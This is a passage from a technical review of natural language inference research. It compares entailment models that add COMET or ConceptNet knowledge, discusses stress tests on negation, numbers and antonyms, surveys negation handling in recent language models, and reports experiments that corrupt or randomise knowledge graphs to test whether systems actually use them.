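The baseline, VANILLA, is ESIM with BERT's word vectors. The COMET model adds phrases generated by COMET, CONT adds ConceptNet's word vectors, and a fourth model adds both. GPT-LF is GPT-2 large writing the label before an explanation, and GPT-EF writes it after. There are also two ensembles and the older model with pre-BERT word vectors.

All the models write an explanation as well as a label. BLEU again measures overlap with a human-written explanation. BLEURT is a trained model's estimate of how people would rate the explanation, and higher (here, less negative) is better.

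| Model | Label accuracy (%) | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-BERT model | 84.21 | −0.871 | 19.77 |
| Baseline (VANILLA) | 89.20 | −0.820 | 19.71 |
| COMET | 88.97 | −0.822 | 18.84 |
| CONT | 89.02 | −0.799 | 20.10 |
| COMET + CONT | 89.07 | −0.809 | 19.66 |
| GPT-EF | 87.89 | −0.624 | 21.70 |
| GPT-LF | 89.70 | −0.577 | 26.90 |
| Ensemble | 90.24 | −0.576 | 27.10 |
| Filtered ensemble | 90.24 | −0.577 | 27.09 |

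Neither COMET nor ConceptNet raised label accuracy above the baseline. The largest loss, 0.23 points for COMET, is about 23 pairs in a test set of just under 10,000, so it could easily be chance. GPT-LF labeled about 50 more pairs correctly than the baseline, and the ensembles about 100 more. GPT-LF's explanations were also much closer to the human ones, whereas COMET's were further from them than the pre-BERT model's.

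Two systems from other teams scored higher still. NILE, which is also based on GPT-2 but predicts the label with an additional model, reached 91.49%, and WT5-11B, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.3%. NILE's lead over GPT-LF is several times the largest difference between the baseline and the models with COMET or ConceptNet, so system design evidently mattered more on this dataset than adding a knowledge source.

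### What the stress tests contain

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first read 100 errors that a strong model of the time had made on MultiNLI. In 29% of them, the number of words shared by the two sentences had misled the model. Negation words accounted for 13%, missing world knowledge for 12%, opposites for 5% and numbers for 4%. They then wrote programs to produce thousands of sentence pairs with the same difficulties.

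| Test | Construction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | replace a word with its opposite from WordNet | "I love the Cinderella story." / "I hate the Cinderella story." |
| Numbers | change or qualify a number in a sentence from an algebra problem | Tim has 350 pounds of cement / Tim has less than 750 pounds |
| Word overlap | add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" |
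| Negation | add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" |
| Length mismatch | add "and true is true" to the premise five times | a premise with twenty extra words |
| Spelling | misspell one word of the hypothesis | "I saw Tipper with him at teh movie." |

The added phrases are always true, so they don't change the label, and a model only has to ignore them. Naik and colleagues call these distraction tests, as opposed to the competence tests on antonyms and numbers.

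Naik and colleagues left out a stress test for world knowledge because they saw no easy way to build a large one without human writers. Avoiding one of the errors they had found required knowing that the sun has not risen while it is still night, which is much the sort of fact that ConceptNet and COMET are meant to supply. The tests can therefore show whether a source of commonsense knowledge has side effects on other kinds of reasoning, but they hardly measure its main benefit.

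The name of the negation test is also misleading. A model can pass it without understanding negation if it ignores an irrelevant clause that contains "not". When the models of 2018 failed this test, most of the additional errors were pairs wrongly labelled neutral. Naik and colleagues had expected pairs wrongly labelled contradiction, and concluded that the extra words had hurt accuracy more than the "not" had.

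Every pair in the antonym test is labeled a contradiction, so a model's score is the share of pairs it classifies that way. But replacing a word with its opposite does not always produce a contradiction. In a sample of 100 pairs, at least two of three annotators agreed with the label for 86.

The numbers test has all three labels. A pair is an entailment if the hypothesis states a correct bound, as with Tim's cement. Swapping the premise and hypothesis makes the pair neutral, because someone with less than 750 pounds need not have 350. The program creates contradictions by changing the number or putting "less than" or "more than" in front of it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) gives the example of a premise that Adam spent 1/6 of his life in adolescence and a hypothesis that he spent less than 1/6.

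### The scores by kind of reasoning

The next table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%.

| Model | Antonyms | Numbers | Negation | Word overlap | Length | Spelling | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-BERT model | 36.36 | 36.55 | 45.31 | 47.17 | 53.44 | 52.42 | 48.69 |
| Baseline | 37.94 | 32.24 | 52.03 | 55.46 | 65.21 | 62.90 | 56.94 |
| COMET | 34.54 | 35.48 | 52.85 | 57.31 | 64.15 | 62.33 | 57.05 |
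| CONT | 32.50 | 40.28 | 53.38 | 52.10 | 64.35 | 62.77 | 57.09 |
| COMET + CONT | 44.43 | 34.16 | 49.36 | 51.34 | 64.39 | 63.03 | 56.26 |
| GPT-EF | 51.81 | 31.33 | 38.44 | 55.91 | 60.97 | 58.20 | 52.74 |
| GPT-LF | 54.84 | 28.80 | 42.82 | 64.06 | 68.72 | 67.07 | 59.28 |
| Ensemble | 37.97 | 34.03 | 52.51 | 58.13 | 67.45 | 65.92 | 59.19 |
| Filtered ensemble | 52.53 | 28.54 | 42.18 | 63.70 | 68.02 | 67.10 | 58.99 |

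The paper's text does not always match its tables. The text describes COMET + CONT as the best model on e-SNLI and the worst on the stress tests. In the tables, it scores slightly below the baseline on e-SNLI, and both GPT-EF and the pre-BERT model score lower than it overall on the stress tests.

The overall score pools all the items. The distraction tests are each built from the whole MultiNLI development set, so their items far outnumber the 7,596 number pairs and 3,295 antonym pairs. If the six tests count equally, GPT-LF still leads the baseline, by 54.4% to 51.0%, but the four BERT-based models are all within about a fifth of a point of one another. Adding COMET or ConceptNet mostly shifted the model's errors from some pairs to others, with little change in their number.

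CONT did worst of all on antonyms, probably because it aligns "love" with "hate" without indicating that they are opposites. KIM, which has a separate WordNet feature for antonyms, gained 16 points on the antonyms in the Glockner set. It would probably do well on Naik and colleagues' antonyms too, but with an unfair advantage, because they took them from WordNet.

The word-overlap and negation tests differ only in the phrase added to the hypothesis, so comparing them isolates the effect of "false is not true". For the baseline, this phrase lowers accuracy by 3.4 points more than "true is true" does. The difference is 21.2 points for GPT-LF and 17.5 for GPT-EF. GPT-2 handles a meaningless addition better than the other models, but does much worse if the addition contains "false" and "not".

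GPT-2's success on antonyms and its failure on negation may have the same cause. The four BERT-based models rank in exactly opposite orders on the two tests, with CONT worst on antonyms and best on negation, and COMET + CONT the reverse. Both GPT-2 models score higher than all four on antonyms and lower than all four on negation. This pattern would be expected if the models differ mainly in how readily they answer "contradiction" when they see a sign of opposition. That tendency would help with "love" and "hate" but hurt with "false is not true". A count of the wrong labels on the negation test would show whether this explanation is right, but Schuff and colleagues do not report one, and the models of 2018 made a different kind of error on that test.

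The scores on numbers are all poor. With this many pairs, CONT's 40.28% and GPT-LF's 28.80% are both too far from the one third expected from guessing to be luck. CONT still got most pairs wrong, and GPT-LF scored below chance, so it must have followed a rule that the test was built to defeat. Naik and colleagues found that models in 2018 followed two such rules. They answered "entailment" when the sentences shared most of their words, and "contradiction" when they saw "more than" or "less than", which crowdworkers often use when they write contradictions.

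The pre-BERT model came second on numbers, ahead of every model that used BERT or GPT-2 except CONT. This fits the paper's view that stored knowledge can hinder reasoning about numbers. But a better learner also picks up more of the accidental patterns in its training data, and that alone would lower its score on this test.

### How far the comparison isolates the source

The baseline already has BERT's stored knowledge, and GPT-2 differs from BERT in more than stored knowledge. GPT-2 large has about 770 million parameters, more than twice as many as the larger version of BERT. It also processes text only from left to right, was trained on different text, and outputs its label as a word. Any of these differences could have produced its high and low scores, so the table compares whole systems and only indirectly compares sources of knowledge.

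All the models were trained on image captions from e-SNLI, whereas the distraction tests use altered MultiNLI pairs. The paper does not report the models' accuracy on the unaltered pairs, so GPT-LF's 64% on word overlap could mean that the added phrase did a lot of harm, or that GPT-LF would have scored little more than 64% without it. The models that Naik and colleagues tested were trained on MultiNLI itself and do have this baseline, with scores of 64–75% on the ordinary pairs.

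It is also unclear how much the scores would vary if the models were retrained. Schuff and colleagues trained each BERT-based model five times and reported the run with the median accuracy on e-SNLI. Two runs can have similar scores on ordinary pairs and still differ by several points on unusual ones, so the eight-point gap between CONT and the baseline on numbers is less certain than the number of test pairs suggests.

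### Why the ensembles did not combine the strengths

An ideal combination would recognise antonyms as well as GPT-LF does and handle numbers and negation as well as CONT does. A system that used the best single model for each test would average 58.1% over the six tests. The ordinary ensemble averaged 52.7% and the filtered one 53.7%, both below GPT-LF alone.

The ordinary ensemble takes a majority vote among five models. Four are the baseline and its three variants, which share most of their design and so tend to make the same mistakes. They can outvote GPT-LF even when it is right. On antonyms, the ensemble scored 37.97%, nearly identical to the baseline's score.

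In the filtered ensemble, GPT-EF checks each model's vote against its explanation. The BERT-based models often wrote poor explanations, such as "playing a piano requires one to be on the hands", so the filter probably removed many of their votes. The ensemble scored within about two and a half points of GPT-LF on every test, and lower than any other system on numbers.

COMET + CONT combines two sources inside one model, and its results are no more predictable. It did better on antonyms than either source alone, but worse than either on numbers, negation and word overlap. The classifier learns from SNLI captions how much to rely on each source, and those captions contain few of the difficulties in the stress tests. A system that sent each pair to a suitable model would first have to recognise what kind of reasoning the pair needs, which is easy for a pair full of digits but hard for most others.

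### Why earlier language models ignored "not"

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019), BERT completes both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". Kassner and Schütze added a negation to thousands of fill-in-the-blank facts and compared the answers. For facts from ConceptNet, the larger version of BERT kept the same first choice after negation 31% of the time, and its rankings of all possible words with and without the negation had a correlation of 0.89. BERT was the best of the models they tested.

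They suspect that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for a model to learn from them. Their follow-up experiment suggests that rarity is only part of the problem. They trained a new BERT on artificial statements, half positive and half negative, such as "someone is good" and "someone is not bad". It correctly completed about 90% of the statements it had seen but only 20% of new ones, whether positive or negative. After they fine-tuned it to classify statements as true or false, it classified every new statement correctly.

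An entailment model is trained on labels of this kind, so it has a chance to learn negation that a model trained only to fill in blanks lacks. However, crowdworkers often wrote the contradictions in SNLI and MultiNLI by adding "not" or "no", so a model trained on these datasets may learn that negation words signal contradiction, regardless of what they negate.

A second experiment by Kassner and Schütze is closer to the stress test. They took ConceptNet facts that BERT had completed correctly and put a single misleading word before each one. Given "Talk? Birds can", for example, BERT answered "talk". With the most misleading words, BERT got only 17% of these facts right, and 29% when 20 neutral sentences separated the word from the fact. In both this experiment and the "false is not true" test, a model fails because it cannot ignore irrelevant text.

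Training a model on a distraction can remove the problem, but the improvement may not carry over to similar distractions. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) reports that a small number of examples from the negation or word-overlap test was enough to close the gap with ordinary pairs. Naik and colleagues, however, had trained a simple model with the phrase "false is not true". Its accuracy was 69% with that phrase but 49% with "green is not red", so it had learned to ignore only the phrase it was trained on.

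A larger model still did worse on negation. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on SNLI scored 92.1% on ordinary SNLI pairs but 74.4% on a diagnostic set about negation.

### Why they were weak on numbers

NumerSense, introduced in *Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), tests everyday knowledge of numbers. Statements from GPT-3 later helped T5 on this test. Each item is a commonsense sentence with the number removed, and the model ranks the words "no", "zero" and "one" to "ten" as ways to fill the gap. The table gives the share of the 1,131 basic items for which the model ranked the right word first.

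| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.9 |
| BERT-large | 37.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on 10,492 similar sentences | 54.1 |
| People without reference works | 89.7 |
| People with Wikipedia | 96.3 |

BERT seemed to associate "legs" with "four" whatever the animal. When Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into "a ... usually has ... legs", BERT gave "four" an average probability of 39% and "two" 18%. Even correct answers could change with a small rewording. BERT predicted four wheels for a car, but two when "wheels" became "round wheels".

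NumerSense and the numbers stress test measure different abilities, so NumerSense does not fully explain GPT-2's score on the stress test. A model can correctly state that birds have two legs but fail to judge whether 350 is less than 750, or the reverse. On comparing numbers, Lin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eric Wallace and others, who tried to recover the value 71.0 from a model's vector for "71" and found that BERT represents numbers poorly. Language models process a number as one or more text fragments, and the training objective does not directly require them to order numbers by size.

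ConceptNet and COMET contain little that would help with Tim's cement, because the comparison needs arithmetic and no list of facts could cover every pair of numbers. CONT may score better because of its alignment step, if ConceptNet gives different numbers similar vectors and so leads the model to compare 350 with 750. The knowledge in ConceptNet would then have contributed very little. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, training on the numbers test also closed the gap, but accuracy on ordinary pairs fell, which did not happen after training on negation.

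### COMET and events that did not happen

COMET also handles negation poorly, in a way the stress tests do not detect. Jiang, Bosselut and colleagues (2021) report in *I'm Not Mad* that the version trained on ATOMIC infers from "X opposes racism" that X intends to be a racist. Only 2.1% of the events in ATOMIC are negated, so COMET had few examples from which to learn what follows when something does not happen.

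To address this, they built ANION, a graph of roughly 627,000 inferences about negated events. It covers events with "not", events with other negative expressions such as "refuses to" or "no longer", and events that contradict the original without any negative word, such as eating a salad instead of a hamburger. Crowdworkers then judged ten inferences per question, and the table shows the percentage they found plausible.

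| Type of event | Trained on ATOMIC | Trained on ATOMIC and ANION |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| With "not" | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| With another negative expression | 36.9 | 46.9 |
| Contradictory, no negative word | 46.7 | 50.7 |

Training on ANION recovered about half of the loss for the negated events and slightly worsened performance on ordinary ones. Negative words don't explain all of the difficulty, because accuracy also fell on events without any. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the richer content of these events may be part of the reason.

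Simply reversing COMET's output for an event would not work for its negation. Someone who puts a potato in the oven probably wants to make dinner, but someone who does not may want to as well. People rarely mention not doing something unless there is an alternative, such as using the microwave. A negated event keeps some of the original's implications and loses others, and deciding which itself requires commonsense.

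For an entailment model, negated events matter more than statements like "false is not true". If the hypothesis about the grinning woman were that she has not been shot, COMET might still supply pain and distress, and the entailment model would wrongly detect a conflict with the grin. The COMET model's 52.85% on the negation test does not measure this risk, because the test does not involve events that failed to happen. Schuff and colleagues also used a COMET trained on ConceptNet, where only about 3% of examples are negated.

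### Negation in models of 2025 and 2026

Current models seem much better at ignoring irrelevant additions. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) added up to four irrelevant sentences, some of them tautologies, to logic problems. Average accuracy stayed between 73% and 74% when the models reasoned in ordinary language. It fell by 4–11% when they first translated the problem into formal logic, because they translated the irrelevant sentences too.

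*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tests negation in NLI more directly. A model reads one or more assumptions and a claim, and has to say whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. Doan and colleagues describe the correct answer with a small formula:

r = m · p_a · p_c

Here m is 1 if the assumption and the claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The polarities p_a and p_c are +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negated one. The claim is true if r is 1, false if it is −1 and undetermined if it is 0. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" has r = 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1, so it is false. If the claim is about PlaceB, m is 0, so the claim is undetermined with or without the negation.

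Of seven small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85% on every part of the test. The other four scored below 60% when the events did not match. With one relevant assumption and two irrelevant ones, Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time. Adding or removing "not" in an irrelevant assumption left its answer unchanged in 98.9% of cases. GPT-2 failed at a similar task in 2021, ignoring a "not" that applies to something else, although the sentences in this test are far simpler than MultiNLI's.

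Qwen3-8B did less well on natural text. Doan and colleagues collected 155 sets of four MultiNLI pairs, in which the premise, the hypothesis, both or neither is negated. The model labelled 80.2% of the pairs correctly, but got all four right in only 54.8% of the sets. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%. Qwen3-8B's errors were concentrated in particular sets, since randomly spread errors would have left only about 41% of the sets (0.802 to the fourth power) fully correct.

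Doan and colleagues suggest that natural text may be difficult because a model has to recognise that two sentences describe the same event. In their own sentences, matching events share the same names and verb. In MultiNLI, a model may have to see that a show losing its audience is the same event as people no longer attending it, which is the kind of link that background knowledge supplies. If this is right, some apparent failures on negation are failures to connect the two sentences, and a better source of knowledge could reduce them.

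Small models still mishandle negation when they complete a sentence from memory. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". Given two possible answers, the models preferred the right one 92–97% of the time without negation and 45–58% of the time with it, which is about chance.

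Adding the negation still shifted the models' preference towards the right answer in over 95% of cases. Zhou and colleagues traced the failures to attention in the later layers, which favours words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird". When they stopped those layers from attending to most of the prompt, accuracy with negation rose to 64–69%. The negation did affect the models, but the stored association was stronger. One of the six, a Qwen3 model, scored 55.7%, whereas Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect on the simple NLI sentences. This may be because an NLI premise states the relevant fact, so the model depends less on recall.

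The wording of a negated question can matter as much as its logic. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models, most of them open-weight, about inferences with words like "probably". One question was whether Savir might be at the party if he is probably going to be there. They scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no, so a model that always says yes gets zero. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance.

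Accuracy differed by up to 64 points between questions with a negative adjective ("Is it incorrect that...?") and equivalent questions with "not" ("Is it not correct that...?"). The second form is ambiguous in everyday English because people often use it to invite agreement. Hasan and colleagues also found that most models favoured one answer, yes or no, even on questions without negation, so misunderstanding "not" is not the main cause of the low scores.

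The strongest models do well when the rules are explicit. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models could apply a stated meaning of negation to small logic programs. One common meaning is that "not p" holds whenever nothing proves p. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed all four tested meanings 100% of the time, while the open-weight models struggled. The scores may slightly overstate the models' ability, because a model that misses the difficulty still gets some items right.

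*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to commonsense because it concerns generalisations with exceptions. Most models that scored above 90% overall handled negation reliably. GPT-4o was an exception, falling to chance or below on three of the inference patterns when given no examples.

Reasoning before answering does not always help. *FLUKE* (2025), which makes small changes to the test items of several language tasks, found that neither reasoning models nor other models were clearly better. The effect of negation depended heavily on the task, and there was almost none when the models only had to pick out names.

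### Numbers in models of 2025 and 2026

The evidence on numerical reasoning is older than the papers' publication dates suggest. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) found persistent errors in comparison and basic arithmetic, but in older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) calls inference with numerical expressions challenging for large language models, citing studies from 2023 and 2024. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that takes 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, but cites a 2024 study for it.

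That error may be another case of stored knowledge overriding the question, since 9.11 does come after 9.9 in version numbers and dates. A model can correct this kind of error by working through the digits before it answers or by using a calculator. A leading reasoning model of late 2026 can very likely tell that 350 is less than 750, but nobody seems to have published results for such a model on the numbers stress test. The test's neutral pairs also require the model to notice that a bound does not fix the exact amount.

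### Which results belong to the models of 2021

GPT-2's 28.80% on numbers and its 21-point loss from "false is not true" should not guide a choice between sources today, because they come from a small model fine-tuned on image captions. The claim that stored knowledge hinders reasoning about numbers and negation was too general even in 2021, since GPT-2's stored knowledge was only one of several differences from the baseline. Zhou and colleagues found a narrower problem that has lasted, in which a strong association from pretraining outweighs a "not" that the model has registered.

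The results for CONT and the ensembles depend less on the date, because they follow largely from how those systems are built.

COMET will continue to have difficulty with negated events as long as people use the same versions of it. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the mostly affirmative training data of both the original COMET and the 2020 version, and dialogue systems built in 2026 still use the 2020 version. A designer who wants COMET's inferences could check each phrase for negation and skip COMET when there is any, but the pairs containing those phrases would then get no added knowledge.

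## Do accuracy gains show that the model reasons better?

Accuracy gains alone don't show that the model reasons better. Adding a knowledge source to an entailment model usually also adds parameters, computation or text, and sometimes information about the correct label. Any of these can raise accuracy even if the knowledge is useless. When researchers replaced the knowledge with nonsense, some systems lost their whole gain and others lost nothing. The best evidence from NLI that a model uses the knowledge it receives is for WordNet's word relations. The evidence for other sources is thinner, and much of it comes from question answering.

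### What would have to be true

Suppose a model labels the grin pair "neutral", then switches to "contradiction" when given the statement that people who have been shot usually show distress. The statement explains the switch only if it is relevant to the pair, the model uses it, and its content causes the label to change.

These conditions can come apart. A model can ignore a relevant statement. It can also change its answer just because it has more text to process, since even meaningless text raised accuracy in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. Comparing accuracy (A) with matched knowledge, random knowledge and no knowledge helps to separate the causes:

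total gain = (A_matched − A_random) + (A_random − A_none)

The first bracket measures the effect of the knowledge's content. The second measures the effect of everything else that came with it, including any harm from irrelevant text. Most papers report only the sum of the two.

### What human raters noticed

Schuff and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge the output of seven of the models whose automatic scores had differed widely. Two annotators first rated how much outside knowledge 250 e-SNLI pairs required. They agreed on 179, from which the researchers drew 50 pairs that need little knowledge and 50 that need a lot. Crowdworkers then saw each model's label and explanation for these pairs, along with the dataset's reference answers.

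Each answer received five ratings on each of four questions, making 500 ratings per system and 4,000 per question. The study had 290 participants, and the researchers discarded the 31% of responses that took less than five minutes.

| Question | Overall effect of the system (p-value) | Systems that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label correct? | 0.072 | none |
| Is the explanation correct? | 0.001 | filtered ensemble from the baseline and from COMET + CONT |
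| Is the explanation grammatical? | 0.048 | none |
| Does it include the commonsense needed? | 0.004 | none |

WT5-11B had the best automatic scores but did not differ significantly from any other system on any question. The reference answers ranked in the lower half on all four questions, and last on whether the label was correct.

The improvements may make no difference to users, and the explanations give this reading some support. In one pair, the premise describes a man playing the accordion while happy people pass by, and the hypothesis describes him performing a mime act while angry people glare at him. CONT's explanation of the contradiction was that "people can not be playing and angry at the same time". The reference explanation mostly just repeats the two sentences with "either" and "or" between them, so a rater might reasonably prefer GPT-LF's "Happy people are not angry people."

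The other reading is that the labels are noisy and the study was too small to detect the differences. This reading is more convincing for labels. Accuracy on e-SNLI ranged from 89.0% to 92.3% among the seven models, a difference of about 3 pairs in 100. If raters accept around 80% of labels, the difference between two systems with 500 ratings each has a standard error of about 2.5 points, even if every rating is independent, so a three-point gap would probably not reach significance. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that readers dispute many of SNLI's published labels. A model can therefore gain accuracy by learning to reproduce labels that most people would reject.

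The size of the study does less to explain the results for the explanations, which could differ on all 100 pairs and whose BLEU scores differed by up to ten points. Even these results look fragile, because only the filtered ensemble was significantly better than the baseline, although it gets its explanations from GPT-LF.

The raters' odds of accepting a label or an explanation were about 1.3 times higher for pairs that need a lot of outside knowledge than for other pairs. If missing knowledge were the models' main weakness, we would expect the odds to be lower for these pairs, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

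Schuff and colleagues conclude that e-SNLI may no longer distinguish strong models, and suggest adding explanations to the stress tests. A better dataset would still not show whether a model used the knowledge it received, because the explanation a model generates can differ from the process that produced its label.

### Corrupting every fact in ConceptNet

Perturbing the knowledge graph is a more direct test. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained two question-answering systems, RN and MHGRN, that both combine BERT with ConceptNet. They then froze the systems, altered every edge of the graph, and measured accuracy again.

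They altered the graph in five ways. The first four were swapping relations between edges, replacing each relation with the least plausible one, redirecting edges to unrelated concepts, and deleting all but ten edges. The fifth used reinforcement learning to find implausible relations that still kept accuracy high. The researchers also ran a test in which they left the graph alone and replaced the vector that summarises it with zeros. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

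| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph component | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Intact | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Edges redirected | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
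| Learned replacement | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, the simple alterations and the deletion removed the gain, as expected if the systems use the graph. Raman and colleagues emphasize the learned replacement more, which preserved slightly over half of the gain. In one case, it changed the link between "print" and "handwritten" from Antonym to NotDesires, which makes no sense to a person.

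However, the learning algorithm was rewarded for keeping the systems' predictions close to the correct answers, so it searched for false relations that the systems process like the true ones. Its success shows that the systems do not interpret relations as people do, but it doesn't show that they ignore the graph.

The OpenBookQA results are much worse for the claim that the graph supplies knowledge. The graph appeared to add five or six points, yet deleting nearly all of it lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Most of the gain remained even when the graph vector was zero. Training with a graph component may have improved how BERT processed the text, or the baseline may have scored low by chance. In either case, the gain did not depend on facts about the test questions.

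People also found little use in the facts that the systems relied on most. Three raters judged the paths through the graph to which MHGRN had given the most attention, using 30 correctly answered questions from each dataset. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 1, they gave paths from the intact graph an average of 0.08 for CommonsenseQA and 0.11 for OpenBookQA, though the raters agreed only slightly.

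A system that keeps its accuracy when the graph is corrupt may have learned to ignore poor knowledge, which is useful when the graph is as noisy as ConceptNet. Raman and colleagues suggest that such systems can exploit a small amount of useful information in a bad graph. But such a system should still do better with good knowledge than with bad. RN and MHGRN both did so on CommonsenseQA, but on OpenBookQA the intact graph was no better than the corrupted ones for RN and barely better for MHGRN.

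### A counter that beat the graph networks

Even when a system depends on the graph, it may be doing something simpler than its design suggests. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pruned three graph networks for question answering to see which parts they needed. The networks needed the type of relation and whether a concept came from the question or the answer, but not the vectors that identify each concept.

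They then built a replacement that gives each edge a single number, based only on those types, and adds the numbers up. It has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN, the best of the three networks. An even simpler version counts the edges of each type and passes the counts to a small network. The table shows accuracy on a CommonsenseQA test set. RoBERTa processes the text in every case.

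| Graph component | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.7 |
| QA-GNN | 73.4 |
| Plain counts of edges | 73.6 |
| Sum of learned edge values | 74.5 |

One CommonsenseQA question asks where to find a bar before travelling a long distance. If ConceptNet has an AtLocation link from "bar" to "airport", the plain counter adds one for the answer "airport", as it would for any other answer with such a link. The long journey makes "airport" the right answer, but it affects the count only if it produces links of its own.

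This is weak evidence of reasoning, but the graph does contribute something. A five-point gain over text alone is too large to dismiss, and the counter has too few parameters for its size to explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from how the dataset was made, since every CommonsenseQA question is based on ConceptNet concepts and relations. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on OpenBookQA also rose, from 64.8% to 70.3%. This seems at odds with Raman and colleagues' finding that deleting the edges made no difference on the same dataset. But the two teams used different text models, and Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.4 points for the version without a graph.

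Counting links is riskier in NLI than in question answering. "Wheat" has a strong link to "corn", but the right label for the field pair is contradiction, so a measure of how closely the two sentences are related would lead to the wrong label. The type of link matters more. KIM's features record that type but not the words themselves, so in this respect KIM also counts links, though it first selects which words to compare.

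### Teaching a system when to ignore the graph

If a graph helps with some questions and hurts with others, a system could learn to tell them apart. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SALKG*, trained one system with ConceptNet and another without it. For each answer to a training question, they computed a score for how much the graph had helped:

s = p_graph − p_text for the correct answer

s = p_text − p_graph for a wrong answer

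Here p is the probability that each system assigns to the answer. If s exceeds a small threshold, the graph counts as useful. SalKG learns to predict this from the question, the answer and the graph, and uses the prediction to weight the systems. The fullest version also learns which parts of the graph to attend to.

As a control, Chan and colleagues trained the same design with random indications of usefulness. The table shows percentage accuracy on CommonsenseQA with RoBERTa.

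| System | RN | MHGRN |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Graph always used | 71.4 | 73.1 |
| SalKG design, random indications | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SalKG | 74.1 | 73.4 |

SalKG beat its random counterpart by 4.0 points with RN and 1.4 with MHGRN. The two have the same size and structure, so the difference comes from what SalKG learned about the graph's usefulness. This supports the view that a system can learn to ignore poor knowledge and keep using good knowledge. The gain over always using the graph was much less consistent, at 2.8 points with RN and 0.2 with MHGRN. With ALBERT, a stronger text model, SalKG scored 75.9% on the official test, compared with 75.6% for an earlier entry that used the same text and graph models.

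Chan and colleagues also gave the system the indications of usefulness for the test questions, which can't be produced without the correct answers. Accuracy with MHGRN rose to as much as 98.6%. They present this as an upper bound and then build a system that works without those indications. The large jump shows that a score means little when the selection of knowledge depends on the label, as it does with the judge in the study by Jayaweera and colleagues.

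### Random facts and noise during training

A system whose graph is corrupted after training may do worse simply because it has never seen such input. Training a second system on random knowledge from the start avoids this problem, because that system can adapt to the random knowledge.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, 2023) did this for several systems that add a knowledge graph to a pretrained language model. One was ERNIE, which Bauer and colleagues had adapted for NLI. These systems normally find the names in a text and look up the matching entries in the graph. Fu and colleagues instead gave them randomly chosen entries, in both training and testing. In another version, they replaced the entries with Gaussian noise (random numbers).

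Across 12 datasets, random entries did about as well as matched ones, and noise did about as well as random entries. The first two rows below are typical. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

| System and task | No knowledge | Random | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, classifying what a phrase refers to | 73.6 | 75.4 | 75.3 |
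| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| BERT with short category labels, classifying relations | 84.9 | 83.4 | 87.3 |

ERNIE scores about 1.8 points higher than BERT with either matched or random entries, so the content of the entries made no measurable difference. Fu and colleagues suggest that the entries work like data augmentation, in which small random changes to the training examples keep a model from fitting them too closely. The scores without knowledge for ERNIE and K-BERT were taken from earlier papers, so some of the apparent gain may also come from differences in training.

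To fix this, the researchers added a short label, such as "Grumpy Cat cat animal", instead of full entries from a large graph (last row). Matched labels now beat random ones by 3.9 points. About 2.5 points of that gap are a real improvement over using no labels, and about 1.5 come from random labels making results worse. In a related test, the advantage of matched over random triples shrank as the system received more triples.

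None of these tasks is NLI, and several depend on facts about named people or products. But the result casts doubt on any gain of a point or two from a knowledge graph that was not compared with the gain from random entries. That includes most of the gains from adding ConceptNet to an entailment model.

### Controls on entailment models

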